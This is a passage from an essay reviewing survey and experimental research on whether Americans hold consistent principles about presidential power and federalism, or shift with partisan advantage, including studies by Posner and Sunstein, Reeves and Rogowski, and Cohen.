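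Posner and Sunstein attribute these switches to merits bias, which means sincerely judging a rule or institution by whether it currently yields the results one wants. It is hard to decide whether presidents should be able to bypass the Senate, because there are reasonable arguments on each side, but much easier to decide whether one likes what the current president is doing. People answer the easier question, and the answer to the harder one then seems obvious to them. This would explain how someone can defend a rule with great conviction and drop it when the other party takes office, without feeling dishonest. Posner and Sunstein use a separate term, tactical flip-flop, for when a politician knowingly changes his argument for advantage.

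They offer the surveys as evidence of merits bias, but a gap between the two groups could have another cause. A respondent who had never thought about the limits of a president's power might have backed the president she liked without having any principle to reverse.

### Immigrants who favour the other party

McDowell and Steinberg (2025), in *Do Immigrants’ Partisan Preferences Influence Americans’ Support for Immigration?*, surveyed 3,000 Americans the week before the 2024 presidential election. They asked whether the United States should permit more immigration from Vietnam or from Venezuela, on a scale from 0 to 10. For about half of the respondents, the question also said that most immigrants from that country support Donald Trump and the Republican Party. Among those not told this, about 80 percent assumed the immigrants would vote for the Democrat, Kamala Harris. The added information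 therefore changed which party seemed likely to benefit from more immigration.

Without the information, Democrats averaged 5.3 and Republicans 3.0. The information lowered Democrats' support by 0.9 points and raised Republicans' by 1.3, which closed the gap between the parties. Independents' support barely changed. Strong partisans reacted more than weak ones. For example, support rose 1.7 points among strong Republicans and about 1 point among weak Republicans.

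If Democrats supported immigration only out of a duty to people in need, or Republicans opposed it only to protect wages, the immigrants' votes should have made no difference. Respondents might have inferred something else from the information, such as that the immigrants were better educated. McDowell and Steinberg answer that both parties prefer educated immigrants, so this would have pushed both in the same direction. That is a good reply, but it doesn't cover traits on which the parties disagree. A Democrat might welcome immigrants because she expects them to make the country more tolerant, and she could become less welcoming to immigrants who supported Trump without breaking any of her principles. The shifts were also only about one point in ten, so many other things could influence what a person thinks about immigration.

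### Whether anyone reversed

None of these political surveys could show anyone changing sides, because each respondent answered only one version. Mark Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, makes a related objection to Posner and Sunstein in *Politics as Rational Deliberation or Theater* (2016). He argues that only individuals can flip-flop, and that most of their examples are about groups. They note that Republicans objected when Democrats used reconciliation, a special budget procedure, to pass Obama's health care law in 2010, though Republicans had used it fourteen times since 1981. But one of the objectors, Senator Lisa Murkowski, was 24 in 1981 and not yet a senator. Senate Democrats also defended the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, under Bush and then restricted it in 2013, but more than thirty of the senators on the Democratic side had arrived in between. Tushnet concedes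 that the change could not have passed unless at least one Democrat had switched.

He raises the same objection to the surveys. To find flip-flops, he says, a researcher would have to ask the same people about both presidents and count those who said Bush was right and Obama wrong. He guesses the number would be "close to zero". He also guesses from the surveys that only a small number of people *might* answer this way, though he admits he hasn't worked it out.

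The first guess is plausible, since Uhlmann's students made their answers match when they read both stories. The second doesn't follow from the design of the surveys, because the number can be large if the two groups' answers differ enough, as the arithmetic above shows. Even then the first guess could be right, because a person can give whichever answer suits her side when she sees one version and still avoid contradicting herself when she sees both. Tushnet is also right that such surveys provide little evidence of how often people reverse themselves in public life, where politicians remember what they said last time or are soon reminded by their opponents. To learn that, a researcher would have to follow individuals after power has changed hands. Repeating a survey under presidents of both parties, as pollsters have done on federal and state power, is a partial substitute.

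A swap may also introduce a relevant difference. Tushnet thinks some Democrats could distinguish Obama's signing statements, the comments a president issues when signing a law, from Bush's by saying that Obama's claims to authority were usually narrower and that he made broad ones less often. Republicans could say that reconciliation had never before been used to pass a major social programme with votes from only one party. Tushnet doesn't vouch for these claims, but he thinks the standard for a reasonable distinction is low. By that standard, almost anyone can escape a charge of inconsistency, and the distinctions become as uninformative as conditions that a nativist adds to his principle after hearing the next case.

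Trust in the office-holder is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A voter who believes that a power is safe with an honest president and dangerous with a reckless one can consistently grant it to Obama and refuse it to Bush. But a law usually gives the same power to whoever wins the next election, so her principle gives her little guidance on what the law should be. People also don't usually defend such positions this way. Tushnet quotes Posner and Sunstein's remark that politicians never say they favour the filibuster only under the other party's presidents, because that would sound "self-serving and preposterous". Researchers can find out whether voters hold this principle by asking them beforehand whether the president's identity should matter, as Uhlmann and colleagues did with race. Asking people to judge the rule without knowing who will hold power would prevent trust in a particular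 president from affecting their answers.

People sometimes change their position because they have learned something. Posner and Sunstein accept that living under a powerful president or Supreme Court may lead people to favour limits on it. Tushnet thinks senators changed their minds about the filibuster largely because they were discovering how bitterly divided the parties had become, and old customs no longer worked. He may be right, but learning can't explain a gap in a swap test, because respondents to both versions have lived through the same events. Learning from those events would not make members of the same party favour a power for Bush and oppose it for Obama.

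Tushnet suggests that politics is partly theatre, in which politicians do not necessarily believe what they say and accusing an opponent of flip-flopping is part of the performance. He notes that nearly all of the examples come from the recent past, and suspects that the habit belongs to a period of extreme partisanship. In *Institutional flip-flops*, a blog post about the article, Posner agrees that many flip-flops, and many of the accusations, are "meaningless political posturing". He adds that when a norm is unsettled, people may be trying to settle it in their own favour. Anyone studying values should therefore be wary of treating speeches as evidence of what politicians believe. Anonymous respondents have less reason to perform, though some may still choose an answer just to support their side.

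### Belief in the rule of law

There is also evidence that people's views of presidential power depend on a principle as well as on their opinion of the president. Reeves and Rogowski, in *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, ran four national surveys between November 2013 and January 2015, while Obama was president. They asked people to think about the office rather than any particular president. Only 23 to 28 percent agreed that a president should have the right to enact policies without a vote in Congress. People who approved of Obama agreed more often, by 42 percent to 16 in the first survey, but fewer than half of them agreed in any survey.

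The two political scientists also measured how strongly people believed in the rule of law, the idea that neither citizens nor leaders may act as they please. Holding approval of Obama constant, people one standard deviation above the average in this belief were 15 percentage points less likely to support making policy without Congress than people one standard deviation below it. The same comparison for approval of Obama showed that people with higher approval were 28 points more likely to support it. For appointing judges without the Senate's agreement, the differences were 10 and 39 points. Belief in the rule of law therefore made a difference of its own, but opinions of the president mattered roughly two to four times as much.

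People's views also depended on conditions unrelated to party. In a separate experiment, expected support for a president acting without Congress was 29 percent with the standard wording. It rose to 49 percent when the question included the condition that Congress would not act, and to 54 percent for matters of national security. Adding that the president felt strongly about the issue made no difference. A voter can state conditions like the first two in advance and apply them to presidents of either party, so relying on them is poor evidence of inconsistency.

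For some people, a principle may have outweighed a result they wanted. A survey in February 2015 asked about Obama's decision to defer the deportation of certain immigrants who had arrived as children. Reeves and Rogowski compared people who had the same opinion of Obama and of offering such immigrants citizenship. Those who strongly disapproved of presidents using executive orders were 17 points less likely to support the decision than those who somewhat approved. A principle could explain this difference, but so could merits bias, if people had come to dislike executive orders because they disliked the ones Obama was issuing.

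On each question about presidential power, at least three quarters of the people surveyed in both January and May 2014 gave the same answer both times. That is a sign of real opinions, but Obama was president throughout, so the repeated answers don't show whether those opinions would survive a change of party. Reeves and Rogowski acknowledge that all their surveys took place under a Democrat. They cite a 2007 study by Aberbach, Peterson and Quirk, which found that Americans were also sceptical of unilateral action under George W. Bush, and that Republicans supported it much more than Democrats did. It seems that people are more willing to trust a president from their own party with power, while the public as a whole stays reluctant whichever party is in office.

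## Federalism: how support for states' power follows control of Washington

Federalism was Alexander's example of a principle that people adopt when it suits them. It is one of the easier principles to check, because politicians have argued about it in public for more than two centuries and pollsters have asked voters much the same question about it since 1987. Politicians have often switched sides, but voters' answers have shifted by only a few points when the presidency changed hands.

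### The politicians' record

In 1850 Congress passed a Fugitive Slave Act, which sent federal officials to capture people who had fled slavery to the free states. Slaveholders welcomed this use of national power, and northern legislatures passed laws to obstruct it. South Carolina's leaders listed those laws among their grievances when they seceded in 1860. Historians say the only significant states' right in dispute at the time was the right to enslave people, according to States Newsroom's *Democrats, Republicans alike focus on states’ rights*. In the next century southern politicians again appealed to states' rights to defend racial segregation, and Strom Thurmond ran for president on the slogan in 1948.

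The switch on same-sex marriage that Alexander described happened faster. In 2004, George W. Bush backed a constitutional amendment to define marriage nationally as between a man and a woman. By 2015, when the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage a right in every state, the people who wanted to leave the question to the states were mostly conservatives.

People divided less neatly over marijuana. In 2005 the Bush administration persuaded the Supreme Court that it could enforce the federal ban against patients in California, where state law allowed medical use. Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi did not favor marijuana use, but they filed a brief supporting the patients, arguing that California was entitled to allow medical use even if that was a bad choice.

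On health care, neither party changed its position on states' power when control of Washington changed. Officials from 26 states, mostly Republicans, sued over the Affordable Care Act, Obama's 2010 health insurance law, partly because it pressed states to expand Medicaid. In 2017 Republicans held both the presidency and Congress, but according to SoRelle and Walker (2017), in *Both Democrats and Republicans care about ‘states’ rights’*, many of them still wanted to let each state decide how to run Medicaid. Democrats had lost power and still wanted national guarantees. However, each party's position also favoured the health policy it wanted.

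The latest reversal came in Donald Trump's second term. In June 2025 the White House deployed the National Guard to Los Angeles without the consent of California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, who called the deployment a violation of the state's sovereignty. California sued, citing James Madison, and won. After immigration officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis the following winter, Democrats in Minnesota pushed for more state oversight of the federal government. Their leader in the state senate called this "a matter of states' rights". Nick Brown, the Democratic attorney general of Washington State, told States Newsroom that the phrase used to make him think of segregationists, but that his view had evolved.

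SoRelle and Walker conclude that neither party has a principled position on states' rights and that both have always used national power when it served their goals. They examined every federal law from 1990 to 2012 that preempted state power, meaning that it limited what states could do. In their view, the parties do not trade places whenever the White House changes hands. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush each signed 64 such laws in eight years, and the yearly average was about the same whichever party controlled the House of Representatives.

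The equal totals are weaker evidence than they look, because Republicans controlled Congress for six of Clinton's eight years and a simple count gives a rule about electric bicycles the same weight as one about credit cards. The kinds of law each party passed are more informative. When Democrats controlled the House, 57 percent of these laws set a floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Under Republicans, only 33 percent did, and the rest set a ceiling on how much states could regulate. Both parties were therefore fairly consistent about regulation, and overrode the states in whichever direction fit their view of it.

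Bulman-Pozen's *Partisan Federalism* (2014), a law review article, argues that states normally check the national government because the party out of power in Washington uses them to fight back. In this account, Americans think of themselves as Democrats and Republicans more than as citizens of a state, and they identify most with a state when their party governs it but is out of power nationally. They may also identify with states they don't live in, so a Democrat in Texas can feel that California's governor represents her. If this is true of ordinary voters, their support for states' power should depend both on which party controls Washington and on which party controls the states.

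### Nearly forty years of one question

From 1987 to 2012, Pew asked people in its surveys of American values whether they agreed that the federal government should handle only what local government cannot. In *Federalism Part 2*, Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth (2026) combined the answers with a 2020 survey and their own May 2026 poll of 1,059 adults. A majority agreed in every survey. In both parties, agreement was on average three percentage points higher when the other party held the White House.

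The shift is real but very small. A voter who copied the politicians would have switched back and forth between yes and no several times since 1987, and if many voters had done so, the average would have moved by far more than three points.

Researchers disagree about whether Democrats and Republicans react equally. *Ideology and Support for Federalism in Theory* (Glaser, Berry and Schildkraut, 2023) builds on Dinan and Heckelman (2020), who used the same Pew question and found that Democrats' support for decentralization rose when Republicans controlled Washington, while Republicans' support barely moved. Goldberg and colleagues found the same small movement in both parties. This may be because they isolated the effect of the president's party by adjusting for control of Congress, while Dinan and Heckelman considered control of both the presidency and Congress. Goldberg and colleagues also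 had two surveys taken under Trump and none under Joe Biden, so their estimate of how Republicans react to a Democratic president comes entirely from the Clinton and Obama years. Only the two newest surveys offered a neutral answer.

In *Core Values and Partisan Thinking about Devolution*, Wolak (2016) analysed surveys from 1987 to 2012 and found support for only one of partisan federalism's two predictions. People favoured devolution more when the president came from the other party, but their support was no higher when their own party ran their state. People who believed in limited government also favoured devolution more as the national government grew relative to state and local government, as someone with a sincere principle would.

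Other questions produce much larger swings. According to Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power*, the share of Democrats who say the federal government has too much power rose from 25 to 66 percent in the year to late 2025, after Trump returned to office. Among Republicans it fell from 75 to 58 percent. Both parties stayed close to their long-term averages when Gallup asked whether the government is doing too much that people and companies should do for themselves, with 74 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats saying yes.

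The survey question about power concerns the current government, so people can change their answer without changing their principles. A Democrat who thought Biden had about the right amount of power could apply the same standard to Trump and reach a different answer, because Trump was issuing a record number of executive orders, imposing tariffs on his own authority and using the military at home. The figures from Trump's first term support this. Democrats were out of power then too, but only 44 to 50 percent said the government was too powerful. Something other than the president's party must explain the later increase of at least 16 points, which could be Trump's actions, a stronger dislike of him, or both.

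Republicans are harder to excuse, because fewer of them worried about federal power in a year when the president was plainly using more of it. A Republican could point out that Trump was also cutting federal agencies, but this probably would not have reassured many Republicans if a Democratic president had been sending troops into Texas.

Fiorina and Wang (2024), in *Public Attitudes toward Federalism and the Scope of National Power*, also found signs of both partisanship and attention to events in answers to the same Gallup question up to 2022. Under George W. Bush, whose government took on new powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the share saying "too much" rose among Republicans as well as Democrats. It rose sharply among Republicans again in 2019, under Trump. Older surveys suggest that partisanship has grown. Between 1964 and 2000, Republicans were about 18 points more likely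 than Democrats to call the federal government too powerful, and the two parties' answers tended to rise and fall together. The gap passed 50 points in Obama's first term. Gallup has found a similar change in trust. Since the 1970s, average trust in the federal government has dropped 35 points among supporters of the party out of the White House and only six points among those of the president's party.

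This evidence doesn't show that people who dislike federal power want the states to have it, since they might prefer that Congress, the courts or nobody had it.

### When the rule and the policy conflict

People can answer a general question about states' power without giving up a policy they want. Glaser and colleagues therefore looked for polls on particular issues where some people's view of states' power conflicted with the policy they wanted. They expected conservatives to stick to their view in these cases more often than liberals, partly because conservative thought emphasizes local control more and partly because Republicans value ideological purity more than Democrats do.

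Glaser and colleagues' best-known example is a 2021 poll that asked whether state governments or the federal government should have the larger responsibility for abortion law. At the time, the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling still protected abortion nationally. The table also includes a question asked between 2000 and 2018 about the Supreme Court's ruling that states may not require Bible reading or the Lord's Prayer in public schools. They counted disapproval of that ruling as support for state and local control.

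| Question and group | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| States should lead on abortion: pro-choice respondents | 26% (218 people) | 61% (72 people) |
| States should lead on abortion: pro-life respondents | 52% (27 people) | 62% (224 people) |
| Disapprove of school prayer ruling: never attend services | 31% (1,145 people) | 59% (747 people) |
| Disapprove of school prayer ruling: attend weekly | 59% (711 people) | 73% (1,978 people) |

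Pro-choice and pro-life conservatives gave almost the same answer on abortion law, while pro-choice and pro-life liberals differed by 26 points. Conservatives seem to have followed a rule about states' power, while liberals followed their views on abortion.

But the 52 percent represents about fourteen people. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error would be around 19 points either way on that figure and about 11 on the figure for pro-choice conservatives. The gap among liberals is probably real, but the true gap among conservatives could easily be ten points, despite the near-perfect match in the sample. The claim that conservatives are more principled rests on the difference between the two gaps, which is 25 points with a margin of error of about 24, so it is worth taking seriously but remains unsettled.

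The prayer figures come from much larger groups, and conservatives' answers did depend on religion, by 14 points compared with 28 among liberals. But the question is a poor test of federalism, because a conservative who never goes to church may still favor school prayer and so disapprove of the ruling without caring which level of government decides.

Car emissions make a better test. Federal law has long let California set stricter standards than the rest of the country, and the Trump administration wanted to end this. In 2018, 58 percent of conservatives said California should be able to keep its standards if Washington lowered the national ones. Even among conservatives who did not believe in climate change, 52 percent agreed, though they presumably disliked the policy. Liberals usually prefer national rules, but 83 percent of them sided with California. The question began by saying that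 California had held this power for fifty years, which may have made keeping it sound like the safe answer.

Glaser and colleagues also see liberals as the less principled side in the Covid-19 pandemic, but their own data suggest the opposite. In 2020, 76 percent of liberals said the federal government should be handling the pandemic, though only 24 percent trusted it more than their state government to do so. With Trump as president, liberals could have decided that pandemics were a matter for the states. Most still thought the job was federal and that the person in charge was doing it badly, which is consistent with holding a principle about government. Among conservatives, 43 percent said the federal government should handle the pandemic and 49 percent trusted it more than their state government.

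### Who runs the respondent's own state

If people want their own party to hold power, Democrats in California, which had a Democratic governor in 2020, should have supported states' power more than Democrats in Alabama, which had a Republican one. Rendleman and Rogowski (2022), in *Americans’ Attitudes Toward Federalism*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,052 adults. They combined agreement with ten statements, such as that state governments should take on more responsibility, into a score from 0 to 1. Neither a person's party nor having a governor from that party made a detectable difference to the score. Conservatives scored slightly higher than liberals. Other things being equal, people who called themselves very conservative scored about 0.08 higher than people who called themselves very liberal.

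People's scores also predicted their answers to more specific questions. Those who favoured states in general were more likely to want state or local government to control seven of nine policy areas, after adjusting for ideology and party. Goldberg and colleagues found the same for eight of nine areas in 2026. People who scored one standard deviation higher in favour of the states were about 12 points less likely to want the national government in charge of health policy. If people were only repeating slogans, their scores should not predict their other answers this well.

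The timing of Rendleman and Rogowski's survey may have contributed to their result on party. If Democrats become more supportive of states' power under Republican presidents, the parties should have looked unusually alike in 2020. Some of the support was also weak. In their survey, 84 percent wanted state governments to take on more responsibility and 79 percent wanted the national government to do more to solve pressing problems, so at least 63 percent must have agreed with both. People can consistently want every level of government to do more, but that isn't a preference for the states. The survey also found that 45 percent agreed that states should have the right to secede, compared with only 22 percent in 2026, when Goldberg and colleagues offered a neutral answer.

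Partisanship appears once survey questions turn to specific policies. *Partisanship and Support for Devolving Concrete Policy Decisions to the States* (Doherty, Touchton and Lyons, 2025) used a 2022 survey that asked who should decide whether to adopt such policies. In both parties, support for letting the states decide depended on which party controlled the legislature in the respondent's own state. Democrats and Republicans often differed substantially, mainly because of the respondents most likely to have heard their party leaders' views.

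These results seem to differ from Rendleman and Rogowski's because the studies measured different things. Rendleman and Rogowski compared people by their governor's party, and in some states the governor and the legislature belong to different parties. More importantly, they asked about the general principle, while Doherty and colleagues asked people to judge particular policies. A voter can sincerely believe that states should run more of their own affairs and still hesitate to let Texas set its own abortion policy. Her stated principle would then be a poor guide to her judgments of particular policies, even though she states it consistently.

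Goldberg and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single survey, which asked whether state governments are faster and cheaper than the national government and have better ideas. On a five-point scale, Republicans' average agreement rose from 3.21 in strongly Democratic states to 3.76 in strongly Republican ones, and Democrats' fell from 3.74 to 3.44. But people who trusted their state government were not significantly more likely to want it to have more authority. Opinions about how well the states perform seem to follow party more closely than opinions about how much power they should have. *Feelings of state pride*, another study using the 2020 election survey, found more support for devolution among people who were proud of their state.

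### Experiments on the level of government

All these surveys have the same weakness, which is that people who prefer state government may simply expect better policies from it. In *Federalism and citizen preferences*, Schnabel, Souris and colleagues (2026) separated that preference from expectations about policy with an experiment in Germany. In September 2024 they asked 1,893 people to rate six proposed policies, each described briefly, from 0 to 10. The descriptions varied at random in whether the federal or state government adopted the policy, which of them paid for it, whether it would work, and whether it would change the differences between regions.

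Who adopted the policy had no detectable effect on people's ratings. People rated policies half a point higher when the federal government paid for them, but whether the policy would work mattered by far the most. Earlier surveys had found that Germans want the federal government to decide most issues. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that respondents in those surveys assumed federal policies would work better or treat regions more equally.

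The result fits the political scientist Nicholas Jacobs's finding, as summarised in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *How Americans Think About Federalism*, that Americans generally don't consider the level of government when they judge a policy. But an American could be glad that a national law protects abortion and still believe the states should have decided, and a rating from 0 to 10 would measure only how much they liked the policy. The German descriptions also left out political parties, so they cannot show how respondents judge policies when their opponents are in charge.

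In the United States, states can preempt their towns and counties just as Congress can preempt the states, and local officials have an obvious stake in resisting. *Concede or Resist?* (2025) reports two experiments that measured the views of more than 1,000 local officials before and after they learned which party ran the state government that was trying to overrule them. The officials became substantially more opposed to preemption when it was the other party and more supportive when it was their own. Their willingness to sue, refuse to comply, or press for more local autonomy rose or fell accordingly.

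This is better evidence of individual change than any of the polls, because the same officials answered twice. These officials also think about the division of power as part of their job, so ignorance can't explain the change. Some extra resistance to a hostile state government might be reasonable, since an official could expect it to follow one intrusive law with another. It is harder to see why officials who care about local autonomy should mind losing it less when their own party takes it away.

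### No principle, a weak principle or a higher one

Partisanship alone does not easily explain people's views on federalism. If nobody had a principle about it and people supported whichever government was on their side, answers to the general question should swing by far more than three points. It would also be hard to explain the conservatives who sided with California on emissions, or the liberals who wanted Trump's government to handle the pandemic. Partisanship does fit much of the politicians' record, and Posner and Sunstein's merits bias would explain how voters could favor their own side without noticing.

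People who change sides may instead be following a higher principle, such as that someone should check whoever holds power in Washington. Some people do seem to think this way. A December 2025 survey by the Institute for Governance and Civics (2026) at Florida State University found that people who were more pessimistic about political leaders were more likely to support rules limiting partisan power, whichever party held office. Gallup also found that 58 percent of Republicans considered the federal government too powerful even while their own party ran it.

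But most people don't follow this principle. Someone who wants to check whoever holds power should be at least as worried when her own party wins, yet in both the Pew and the Gallup data, people become less worried. "Check the other side" describes their behaviour better, and as a rule for dividing power it has the same defect as trusting only honest presidents.

Another higher principle would fit better, though it is less noble. A person might care about abortion, clean air or low taxes and think that whichever level of government delivers the policy she wants should decide. She would often change sides on federalism without being inconsistent, because the level of government is irrelevant to her principle. Glaser and colleagues think many liberals are like this, and SoRelle and Walker think both parties are. Such a person would be inconsistent only if she also said that states' rights matter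 in themselves. The German experiment suggests that many people, if they knew how well a policy would work, would readily admit that states' rights don't matter in themselves.

The evidence best supports the view that the American public as a whole holds a real but weak principle about states' power. People have a stable general leaning on the question, and it predicts many of their other answers. But they set it aside fairly often when the issue is concrete and following it would benefit the party they oppose. Politicians set theirs aside more often, perhaps because they have more at stake.

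A few politicians say they will support states' power even when it leads to policies they dislike. Ken Ivory, a Republican who leads Utah's commission on federalism, told States Newsroom he had warned the speaker of the Utah House that they would have to stand with Newsom on matters of state jurisdiction, even when they disliked his policies. The speaker agreed. Jennifer Dailey-Provost, a Democrat on the same commission, would rather argue for gay and transgender residents' rights in Utah, where her party usually loses, than rely on Washington to protect them. In December 2025, legislative leaders from 30 states unanimously approved a declaration on the states' right to make their own laws. But such promises mean little until keeping them requires a sacrifice. Karen Camper, who leads the Democrats in the Tennessee House, pointed out that her Republican colleagues had a chance to resist Washington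 in May 2026, when Trump was pressing states to redraw congressional districts, but they passed the new map.

### Following the same people

More polls of the usual kind won't show how many people hold each principle, because each poll samples different people. A three-point shift could mean that only three people in a hundred changed their minds, or that thirty changed in one direction and twenty-seven in the other. The group of people who call themselves Republicans has also changed since 1987, so some of the change in Republicans' answers may come from people joining and leaving the party.

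A researcher would have to interview the same people at least twice under one president and again after the other party took over. The interviews under one president would show how much people's answers vary when power hasn't changed hands. Each interview should include the general question and a set of concrete disputes, including some where state control would produce a policy the respondent dislikes. In the first interview, the researcher should ask people which party they support, and group them by that answer throughout. The researcher should also ask then which circumstances would justify a different answer, so that nobody can add conditions later.

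If people have no principle about federalism, their earlier answers won't help predict their later ones once the researcher knows their party and who is in power. If they have a weak principle, the strongest supporters of states' power will stay among the strongest, while most people shift slightly towards whatever benefits their own side. People who judge federalism by the policy outcomes they want will have stable views on abortion or emissions, but will change their position on federalism whenever doing so favors those outcomes. People who have moved between Democratic and Republican states would be especially useful for finding out how much a respondent's own state government matters.

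Shepard, Daniller and Van Green (2026), in *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory*, report that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, with Trump still president. This could soon help test whether people support states' power to check whoever holds national power or simply to keep power from their opponents. Democrats' support for states' power may now fall, but that would prove little because both motives predict it. Their party has gained a share of national power, and that power has also become less concentrated. A change in Republicans' support would be more informative, since it should rise if they simply want to keep power from Democrats and fall if they want to check concentrated power.

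## Do voters take their positions from their party or from their values?

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that knowing a voter's view on one issue usually isn't enough to guess her view on another. It often would be if voters derived their positions from general principles. Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of the public and measured how closely their answers on different issues went together. On his scale, 0 means that one answer is no guide to another and 1 means a perfect match. For domestic issues such as jobs, housing and aid to schools, the average was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Converse called this connectedness "constraint" and defined it as "the success we would have in predicting" a person's further attitudes after learning one of them (quoted in Coppock and Green 2022).

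Voters with scattered opinions may still have principles. A voter might want the government to build houses because everyone needs shelter, but want it kept out of schools because parents should run them. The candidates' answers may also have been more consistent partly because of their parties. Their positions correlated with their party at an average of 0.39, compared with only 0.11 among the public, so in 1958 party explained very little of what voters thought. The public's answers to two questions about the treatment of Black Americans, one on jobs and housing and one on schools, correlated at 0.57, well above any other pair in the comparison. Converse thought that most voters organise their opinions around groups they like or dislike more than around abstract principles.

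Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, had already asked voters about principles directly, interviewing a random one percent of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with general statements, for example that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. The interviewers then asked about ten applications of these principles, and agreement was below 90 percent on all of them. Majorities contradicted the principles on four applications in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. Among the highly educated, 76 percent in Ann Arbor and 82 percent in Tallahassee thought only taxpayers should vote in city referendums on tax-supported projects.

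Some of these contradictions are doubtful. One statement was that the American Medical Association has a right to increase doctors' influence by getting them to vote as a bloc. Prothro and Grigg counted disagreement as undemocratic, but someone who wants every citizen to have equal influence has a good reason to disagree. The majorities in both cities who would have kept a legally elected Communist from becoming mayor are harder to excuse, unless they had an unspoken exception for people who might abolish elections. Respondents' answers were also a poor guide to what they would do. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet white residents had not tried to stop a Black candidate who campaigned for the office a few months earlier. The answers varied a lot with education but hardly at all with party.

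### The problem of direction

Party matters much more now than it used to. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) describes party and ideology in modern America as so closely correlated that researchers can hardly separate them. A Republican who says people should support themselves and who opposes a welfare programme could have come to these views in different ways. Her belief in self-reliance may have led her to oppose the programme, and perhaps to join the party. She may have disliked the programme first and adopted self-reliance as her reason, which would be principle extraction. Or she may have picked up both views from Republican politicians. Her survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

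Researchers have two main ways to test whether voters take their positions from their party or from their values. They can change what people believe about their party's position while keeping the policy the same, or they can interview the same people several times and see whether their party or their opinion changes first.

### Welfare plans with a party label

In the best-known experiment of the first kind, *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave strongly partisan students an invented newspaper report about either a generous or a stringent welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The stringent plan paid $250 a month and ended permanently after 18 months. Each report said that 95 percent of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan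 and 10 percent of the other's did. The table shows the average ratings of 72 students, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan and the party supporting it | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Conservatives gave their highest rating to a plan more generous than any real programme in the country if Republicans backed it. Students who saw no party label judged the plans by their content. In a second experiment, liberals who saw no party information rated the generous plan 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. When Democrats backed the stringent plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals rated the stringent plan 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both plans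 side by side, and their preference reversed in the same way. Those who saw the labels remembered about as many details of the plans as those who didn't, so they had not simply stopped reading.

The students did not think they were following their party. In the first experiment, they rated its influence on them at 3.25 out of 7 and the influence of their own philosophy of government at 5.88. In a fourth experiment, learning the party's position changed what students assumed about the facts of the plan and which moral values they thought were at stake. This may explain their belief, since a student could then support or oppose the plan on the basis of a value she sincerely held.

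The main result probably overstates the effect of a party label alone, because the reports also quoted politicians' arguments, such as a Democrat's claim that the plan would "lighten the financial burden of the poor". In a further study of 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotations and told some of them only that Democrats opposed the generous plan. Their support averaged 4.07, against 5.20 among those told nothing. The drop was substantial but left them neutral rather than opposed. Cohen also chose students with strong party loyalties and a policy on which few people had settled views. He expected much weaker effects on abortion or capital punishment, where people already know what they think is at stake.

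Barber and Pope used Donald Trump's policy statements, some conservative and some liberal, to test whether people would follow him in both directions. A Republican who did so could hardly be applying conservative principles throughout. They showed people actual statements of each kind. The people most likely to accept Trump's position, whether it was conservative or liberal, were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump and those who called themselves conservative. The last group poses the biggest problem for anyone who tries to learn people's principles by asking them to describe their ideology, because for many of them "conservative" seems to be the name of a group they belong to.

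### Interviewing the same voters again

Outside experiments, a voter who agrees with her candidate may have chosen him for his policies, or she may have adopted his policies after choosing him. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) used repeated interviews to distinguish the two. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed investing part of Social Security, the public pension system, in the stock market. As the campaign publicised the plan, people's opinions of it came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Political scientists had usually explained such patterns by saying that campaigns make an issue matter more to how people vote. Lenz reanalysed four cases and found that some people had learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. He found little sign that the issues had come to matter more.

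Lenz summarised his later book on the subject in YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012). He wrote that voters' earlier policy views "rarely lead them to change votes" during a campaign, and that most people choose a candidate for other reasons, such as the state of the economy that year. Parties can also shift voters' views by enacting policy. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own party had introduced. Unlike Cohen's students, these voters were reacting to real reforms.

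Other researchers have asked whether party also changes more general principles. Paul Goren (2005) followed Americans interviewed in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Their party loyalties were more stable than their support for equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values or moral tolerance. Party loyalty predicted later changes in all of these except family values, and none of the four predicted later changes of party. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) examined moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped develop. The theory traces political views to intuitions about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. Using two sets of repeated interviews and a national survey, they found better evidence that ideology shapes people's answers about these intuitions than that the intuitions shape ideology. Answers to a moral foundations questionnaire may therefore partly reflect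 the political views they are supposed to explain.

This does not mean that politics produces all values. Limited government is already close to a policy position, so politicians have many chances to influence what people say about it. Psychologists also measure broader "basic values", such as concern for other people's welfare and desire for security and order. *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?* (Dias, 2025) reports that these values emerge by about age eleven, before most people learn much about politics, and that they predict opinions on immigration, crime and many other issues in many countries. In Germany and the Netherlands, differences between supporters of different parties account for only 4 to 19 percent of the variation in basic values. Party loyalty is unlikely to have created values that differ so little from one party to the next.

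### Why some opinions last

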